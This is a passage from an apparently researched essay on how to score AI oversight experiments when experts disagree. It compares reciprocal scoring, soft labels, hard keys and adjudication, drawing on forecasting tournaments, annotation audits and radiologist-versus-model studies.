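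If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best guess of their forecast is your best guess of the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could match on any of the three numbers, but if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million can win.

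This depends on everyone who works seriously on a question reaching the same number. On a contested item, qualified experts have done the work and still disagree, so predicting "the expert answer" mostly means predicting which view more of them hold.

Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. To counter this, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team will miss it only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). This helps with facts that anyone might find, but less when someone has a good argument that most of the other team would reject.

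In the first study, researchers recruited people online in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, giving five percentiles for each. The researchers kept answers from 1,284 people, each randomly assigned to one of three groups with five $100 prizes per group. In one group the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, in another to those closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and in the third to people drawn by lottery. Another 17 participants, all superforecasters, competed to be closest to the outcomes. The table shows each group's median error against the outcomes, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower is better.

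| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who aimed at the superforecasters came as close to the truth on the 50th percentile as people who aimed at the truth directly (p = 0.40), but did slightly worse across all five percentiles (p = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

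This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the study doesn't show how well the scores measure individual accuracy, because it compared the accuracy of whole groups and did not test whether the people with the best reciprocal scores were also the most accurate.

### Two teams that agreed

For the second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters in the summer of 2020. Over two weeks, the teams forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, as things stood and under 11 single policies, such as a federal mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order, and two bundles of policies. The teams considered only some of these policies and bundles for 2021. Each person's prize depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median.

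The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a stay-at-home order to work best and prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of contact tracing, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

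Nobody can check the policy estimates directly, but the forecasts that assumed no new policy can be compared with what happened. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who correctly predicted either year's death toll would almost certainly have won less money than one who repeated the median.

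Web tests show two versions of a page to different visitors to find out which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports how well 15 web-testing practitioners predicted the winners of such tests. They agreed with one another fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.53) but matched the real results no better than chance. By the report's estimate, the 15 provided about as much information as 1.8 independent experts. The group was small, and the report comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of web tests and so benefits if human experts look bad. But Squoosh reports a similar problem with its own AI judges, which agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88 and with the results at only about 0.2.

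### Scoring someone who foresaw AI progress

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, where outcomes come too late to be used to reward forecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held that year, shows how such a score could penalise a forecaster who was right when both reference groups were wrong. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers reviewed them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

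Both groups had underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. Bowman and colleagues had used MMLU and QuALITY in their oversight trial. A fourth question was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That happened in July 2025.

Suppose these questions had never resolved, and the organisers had scored people by the squared distance between their forecast and one group's probability. The last two columns below show the penalty for someone who foresaw each outcome and reported 100%.

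| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Penalty against superforecasters | Penalty against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Someone who always answered 50% would have had an average penalty of 0.17 when scored against the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.08 when scored against the experts'. The superforecasters would have had a penalty of only 0.03 when scored against the experts' forecasts. Against the real outcomes, someone who foresaw them would have had a penalty of zero, the experts 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82.

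Extremising the experts' forecasts would have made this worse. Squaring the odds lowers their 25% for the MMLU score to 10%, which raises the penalty for a correct forecast of 100% from 0.56 to 0.81.

These four questions were among the groups' worst, and the errors were related, since anyone who expected slow progress in AI would have missed all four. Across all 38 questions, both groups did far better than educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A crowd like this is a sensible reference for most questions, even though individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

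Checking one group's forecasts against the other's would not have guarded against bias here, because superforecasters and experts were wrong in the same direction. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

### When no outcome arrives

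Peer-based scores worked best in forecasting when the majority was usually right and each person answered dozens of questions independently. The majority is unlikely to be that reliable on contested items. AI overseers may not judge independently either, and Wang and colleagues specifically warn against relying on these scores when the forecasters are machines trained on similar data. Scoring against the crowd had one clear advantage over scoring against real outcomes, which was lower noise on four questions or fewer. That matters little in an experiment that compares two protocols over hundreds of judgements.

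Reciprocal scoring might be more useful for paying the experts who build a soft label than for scoring overseers. A panel whose answers nobody will check has little reason to work hard, and the first study suggests that a prize for predicting another panel would help. But experts who hold a minority view would earn more by reporting the answer they expect from the other panel, so the label would show less disagreement than there really is. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed it told Karger and colleagues that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The designer could instead ask each expert for their own answer and a prediction of the other panel's, and build the label only from the experts' own answers.

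Oversight researchers could also copy the Good Judgment test. They would need questions that experts dispute now but that will be settled within months, such as how ongoing experiments will turn out. Experts would answer first, and overseers would judge the same questions under two protocols. Once the results came in, the researchers could check how often the soft label had favoured the better protocol.

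Even a good result might not hold for questions that stay open for decades. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their ratings of the risks facing humanity by 2100. Their record on resolved questions was therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

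## Contested items: fair credit or hidden error

Most questions that experts dispute will not be settled by a later event, the way forecasts are. The designer of an oversight experiment still has to decide how much credit to give an overseer who sides with a minority of the experts.

### Two arguments about minority answers

The argument for soft labels has four steps:

1. On some items, competent experts can defend more than one answer.
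2. A hard key accepts only one of those answers.
3. An overseer who gives another of them has made no mistake that anyone can point to.
4. So the hard key counts sound judgement as error, and partial credit is fairer.

*The problem with the 'truth'* makes this case for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict, and experts often describe a level of suspicion instead of answering yes or no. The paper proposes recording the spread of opinions when, for example, three radiologists read an ultrasound sign differently, rather than forcing a consensus.

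The first three steps hold for many items, but they don't support the fourth. If a minority answer is fully defensible, it deserves full credit rather than 0.3, even if only three of ten experts chose it. A different argument supports credit in proportion to the label when the label gives the probability that each answer is true.

The argument against soft labels also has four steps:

1. Experts make mistakes, and several can make the same one.
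2. Votes alone do not show which answers are mistakes.
3. A soft label therefore pays for a common mistake and withholds credit from an overseer who avoids it.
4. So soft labels hide errors and penalise the overseers who see through them.

This is a good objection to trusting votes, but it doesn't justify the usual hard key. Designers often build that key from the same votes, so when the majority is wrong, the wrong answer gets full credit.

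### Four questions with the same votes

Suppose ten experts answer four questions with two options each, and every time seven choose A and three choose B.

- One question asks which of two drugs is not safe in pregnancy, and three experts overlook the "not".
- Another asks which of two hospitals is bigger. Seven experts count beds and three count staff.
- Another asks how to treat a torn tendon. Seven experts trained where surgeons usually operate, and three trained where doctors usually start with physiotherapy.
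- Another asks whether a drug prevents strokes. Seven experts rely on a guideline that a recent trial has overturned, and the three who have read the trial are right.

| Question | Fair credit for A and B | Hard key | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (three misread it) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Hospitals (ambiguous wording) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Tendon (two schools) | 1 and 1 if either treatment is acceptable | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
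| Strokes (the three are right) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The hard key gives the right credit on the pregnancy question, but on each of the other three it is off by a full point for at least one answer. The soft label gives the wrong credit on all four, but is never off by more than 0.7. If the tendon question asks which treatment works better, only one answer is right, and the votes don't show which one.

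On these questions, an overseer's soft credit is always 0.3 plus 0.4 times their hard credit. If every item in an experiment split seven to three, the two methods would rank overseers identically, because soft labels would only shrink the differences between their scores. A protocol that stops overseers from misreading the pregnancy question gains 0.4 points instead of 1, and a protocol that leads them to the truth about strokes loses 0.4 points instead of 1.

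Whether a smaller difference in credit between answers is better depends on how often the majority is right. For questions with one true answer on which experts split seven to three, soft credit has a lower average squared error than the hard key if the majority is right less than 85% of the time. If the majority is right 70% of the time, the average squared error is 0.21 for the soft label and 0.30 for the hard key.

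### Asking experts for reasons and a second look

Asking the experts to explain their answers could reveal differences between the four questions that the votes don't show. Experts who missed the "not" would probably withdraw their answers once they saw someone else's explanation. The explanations for the hospital question would mention beds or staff, which would expose the ambiguity. Both groups would stand by their answers about the tendon. On the stroke question, the three experts could cite the trial, and some of the other seven might change their minds.

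*VariErr NLI* is the best test of this idea so far. Four annotators explained their labels, then reviewed all the explanations at least a month later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the 500 items (about 15%) were errors.

Some contested labels were simply mistakes. One passage described Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia. An annotator marked it as implying that the Jesuits helped convert people there, and gave a reason unrelated to the passage. On review, all four annotators rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it.

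A label's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was an error. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the 100 most suspicious were errors. When they used the votes of 100 crowd workers instead, 35 were. Chance would give about 15, so unpopular labels were more likely to be errors, but deleting the top 100 from either ranking would have removed more good labels than bad. When they ranked the labels by the judgements of the other annotators, who had read the reasons given for them, 47 of the top 100 were errors.

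Annotators can also err in both directions when they review their answers. They saw everyone's reasons before judging their own, so some may have given up a defensible answer because a colleague had argued better, and others may have stood by a mistake. Of the rejected reasons for "neither", 60% were rejected only by colleagues, not by the annotators who wrote them.

Chew and colleagues analyzed the same data and found that annotators also differed widely in how readily they rejected their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation above the average had about 3.3 times the average odds of doing so, although four annotators are too few for a precise estimate. Some of what *VariErr NLI* counts as error therefore reflects how self-critical each annotator was.

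Chew and colleagues also found some support for giving credit to minority answers. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds that annotators later disagreed with their own labels were about a third lower. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items.

Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or five minutes per item. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to save this time by having language models write reasons for every possible label and then judge them. Their best setup, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, found 31 errors in its top 100. GPT-4 had found 46 in the earlier study, where it read the annotators' own reasons. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

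Zuo and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the *VariErr NLI* labels before and after removing the errors that people had identified. Removing them made the classifiers match the answers of 100 crowd workers less well, with KL divergence rising from 0.17 to 0.25. Two things could explain this result even if removing the errors was right. The crowd's answers also contain mistakes, so a classifier doesn't score better on this measure by avoiding those mistakes. Training also split probability equally among the labels left on each item, so removing one of two labels raised the other from 0.5 to 1, which probably made the classifiers overconfident.

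### Errors that more votes do not fix

A vote can only show disagreement about answers people consider. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, audited four widely used photo datasets in which annotators had drawn a box around each object and named it. New annotators searched the images again, and at least 11 people classified each object to produce a soft label.

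Most of the errors in the original data were objects that nobody had marked. In the COCO collection, the audit found 16,219 missing objects, 7,736 badly placed boxes and 254 wrong names. Many of the missing objects were small. Under a stricter rule that counted only larger objects with strong agreement, the number of missing objects fell to 2,685. Oversight experiments can have the same gap. If every reviewer checking an AI system's argument overlooks the same flaw, the soft label will show complete agreement that the argument is sound.

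Using 11 annotators did not clearly reduce the number of wrong names either. When experts checked samples, they found serious naming errors in 3.9% of the original COCO labels and 4.4% of the new ones. The new labels also had a slightly higher error rate in the other three collections, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The audit directly measures how much credit soft labels give to mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues asked experts how likely sampled objects were to belong to a proposed class. When the experts thought the class was wrong, the soft labels still gave it an average probability of 0.17 to 0.29, depending on the collection. An overseer who repeated those mistakes would earn about a fifth of full credit.

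Part of the problem was that annotators saw a suggested class before they answered. Compared with annotators who saw no suggestion, they gave that class 17 percentage points more probability on kitchen objects in COCO and 7 points more in the Pascal VOC collection. There was no such effect in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. A statistical correction reduced the COCO effect from 17 points to 7. Experts who label items for an oversight experiment should therefore answer before they see the question writer's key, the debate or the overseers' judgements.

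### Radiologists and models on split images

The chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues, which scored three radiologists against the majority vote of five others, also shows how disagreement affects a comparison between experts and AI models. Four models judged the same images for the same nine findings, and the researchers grouped the results by how strongly the five radiologists had agreed.

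When all five agreed, the independent radiologists matched the key 95% of the time on average, compared with only 63% when the five split three to two. The table shows accuracy on the three findings that Elangovan and colleagues report in the most detail.

| Finding | Votes of the five | Images | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
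| | 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Enlarged heart | 5 to 0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| | 4 to 1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 3 to 2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| Lung opacity | 5 to 0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| | 4 to 1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| | 3 to 2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |

On medical devices, the radiologists led by 26 points when the panel was unanimous and by 5 to 7 points when it was split. On enlarged hearts, the gap between radiologists and GPT-5.1 widened from 8 points to 10.

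Elangovan and colleagues report that the gap between radiologists and AI models fell almost to zero on split images, but they measured it with F1. This score combines the share of reported findings that are in the key with the share of findings in the key that the reader reports. On split images of medical devices, F1 was 0.72 for the radiologists, 0.75 for Gemini 3 and 0.74 for GPT-5.1. But the key was "yes" for 58% of those images, so answering "yes" every time would have given an F1 of 0.73. F1 can also exaggerate gaps. On unanimous images of the enlarged heart, the radiologists' lead over GPT-5.1 (0.70 against 0.33) is based on about six images with a positive key.

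The narrower gap could mean that radiologists have little advantage on difficult images, or that the key is too unreliable to show their advantage. If the majority is right on 70% of the split images and its errors are independent of the readers', a real gap of 26 points would be measured as about 10. The observed gap of 5 points, from only 50 split images of medical devices, is compatible with either explanation. Biopsies or later scans could help decide between them, but the study had none.

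Whatever the cause, split images were a bad basis for ranking models. Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on them, while Gemini 3 was clearly better on images where the panel agreed. Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. On one set of natural language inference items, four language models scored between 69% and 89% where all five annotators agreed, and between 50% and 61% where they split three to two.

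They also applied the method to G-Eval, an AI judge that scores summaries from 1 to 5, using scores from three experts. Where the experts gave three different scores for relevance, any choice of key was arbitrary, and G-Eval matched it 31% of the time, compared with an expected 33% for a typical expert. Where all three agreed, G-Eval matched them only 22% of the time, a failure that an overall score would have partly hidden.

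Exact matching may be too harsh on an AI judge, though. On one summary, all three experts gave 5 for coherence, and G-Eval mostly gave 3 or 4. If the experts would also have accepted a 4, G-Eval's 4s were not errors. Guerdan and colleagues propose recording every rating that an expert finds acceptable, which would show whether the 4s were errors and which of the experts' own disagreements were real.

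### When the soft label is itself uncertain

A panel's votes produce one soft label, but a different panel might have produced another. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) includes this uncertainty in the score. The study used photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had each ranked the most likely of 419 diagnoses.

The researchers drew 1,000 plausible soft labels for each case. The less they trusted the dermatologists, the more the labels varied. In each draw they treated the most probable condition as the correct answer, checked whether it was among a classifier's top three guesses, and averaged the results. For at least a quarter of the cases, the correct answer often changed from draw to draw. With a medium level of trust, the same classifier's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between draws.

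Scoring against a single diagnosis can obscure differences between classifiers. In one case, six dermatologists examined a photograph of a skin growth. The most likely diagnosis was haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, but five of the six had also listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier's top three included haemangioma and two kinds of mole but not melanoma, while another's included both haemangioma and melanoma. Both would get full credit if haemangioma were the key. Averaged over the draws, the first scored 0.70 and the second 1.00 under one of the two statistical models that Stutz and colleagues tried.

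A score of 0.70 is still too high for a classifier that missed a possible cancer, because the label is based on probability and doesn't account for the harm a mistake could do. Stutz and colleagues also grouped the conditions into low, medium and high risk, but many cases remained uncertain even with only three categories.

Their method assumes that the dermatologists answer independently, so it cannot detect errors they share. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that such errors were common on magnified skin images that image-recognition models had consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on ordinary images but only 0.08 on these. Their agreement with one another fell much less, from 0.46 to 0.28 on a related measure.

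On those images, the dermatologists agreed with one another more than with the correct diagnosis, so a soft label built from their answers would often reward wrong answers. An AI overseer that made the same errors would score well. The images are an extreme case because the researchers selected them for being hard.

### Two protocols on 100 items

These problems can determine which of two protocols scores higher. Suppose experts are unanimous on 60 of an experiment's 100 two-option items and split 60% to 40% on each of the other 40. Overseers using Protocol X get 54 of the unanimous items right and side with the majority on all 40 split items. Those using Protocol Y get 57 of the unanimous items right and side with the majority on 20 of the split items.

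| Scoring method | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hard key from the majority | 94 | 77 |
| Expected accuracy | 78 | 77 |
| Agreed items only | 90% (54 of 60) | 95% (57 of 60) |

Overseer X beats overseer Y easily under the hard key but by only one point under the soft labels, and Y does better on the items where the experts agree. The experts split 60 to 40 on each contested item, so under expected accuracy an overseer earns 0.6 for siding with the majority and 0.4 for siding with the minority. X sides with the majority on 20 more contested items than Y, which gains it 4 points, but it scores 3 points lower than Y on the agreed items. If the experts had split 55 to 45, X would gain only 2 points on the contested items and Y would win by one.

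Neither total shows which protocol produced better judgements, because that depends on why the experts split. The next table shows how many items each protocol gets right under different explanations for the split, assuming that unanimous experts are right.

| What is true of the 40 split items | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| The minority misread all of them | 94 | 77 |
| Both answers are acceptable on all of them | 94 | 97 |
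| The majority is right on 24, and Y's overseers dissent at random | 78 | 77 |
| The majority is right on 24, and Y's overseers dissent whenever it is wrong | 78 | 93 |
| The minority is right on all of them | 54 | 77 |

The hard key gives the correct totals only if the minority was wrong every time. Expected accuracy gives the correct totals if the labels are calibrated and Y's overseers cannot tell when the majority is wrong. If they can tell, Y may be 15 points better than X while scoring one point lower. The example of 100 items that split seven to three showed the same weakness.

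### Reporting results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of items, the size of the panel and how common each answer is. In the example, this would show that Y did better where the experts agreed, and that the two protocols led to very different behaviour where the experts disagreed. Every oversight experiment with several expert answers per item should do this, since it requires no further data.

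Small panels do a poor job of sorting items by how much experts agree. If 80% of all experts would choose A on an item, a panel of five will be unanimous 33% of the time, split four to one 42% of the time and split three to two 26% of the time. Items with the same agreement among all experts therefore end up at every level of panel agreement.

Dividing the items also leaves fewer at each level. Y's lead on the agreed items is three items out of 60, which could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 430 agreed items per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95%. Agreed items tend to be easier, so a protocol that helps on them may not help on contested ones.

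For the split items, the designer can report how often overseers sided with the majority and how confident they were, without calling either figure accuracy. Having several overseers judge each item under the same protocol would also help. If Y's overseers were guessing on the split items, two of them would choose the same answer only half the time. If they agreed much more often, something in the items or the protocol was influencing their answers, and the experts could examine the items on which overseers consistently disagreed with the majority.

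### Adjudicating with reasons

In adjudication, experts discuss a disputed item or a further expert settles it. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an adjudicator's decision is just one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise. This criticism is fair when the adjudicator only breaks a tie. If 60% of all experts favour A, about 40% of adjudicators will choose B.

Adjudication is more useful when it can show experts something they missed. An adjudicator who points out the overlooked "not" or finds the new trial gives the other experts a reason they can check. The designer should therefore ask whether a minority's reason holds up when checked, not how many experts agree with it. On the stroke question, a second vote could easily go seven to three again if the seven never read the trial.

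Stutz and colleagues note that adjudication cannot remove uncertainty that comes from limited information, such as when a photograph doesn't show enough to tell two conditions apart. Besides picking a winner, adjudicators should therefore be able to accept both answers, send the question back for rewriting, or leave it unresolved with a probability for each answer.

The extra work is probably acceptable for a few hundred items, since only the contested ones need a second look. But checking only those would miss mistakes that every expert made, so the designer should also send a random sample of the items the experts agreed on for review.

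### Dropping items

Dropping an item is reasonable if its wording is ambiguous and nobody can fix it, but harder to defend if the only reason is that experts disagreed. In the example, dropping the contested items would make Y the winner, but the experiment would no longer show how either protocol works on contested questions, which may be what the designer most wants to know.

It also discards different kinds of items without distinguishing between them. Of the four questions that split seven to three, only the hospital question is faulty. The pregnancy and stroke questions have right answers, and they test whether overseers can avoid a common misreading or notice that a guideline is out of date.

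Even a filter that isn't based on disagreement can change how contested a test is. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), the researchers began with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to grade, but could use only the 78 for which they could reconstruct each dermatologist's diagnoses from the public data. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case, lower confidence and a weaker consensus than the 240 left out. Designers who drop items should publish those items with the experts' votes and the reasons for dropping them, so that other researchers can put them back and rescore the overseers.
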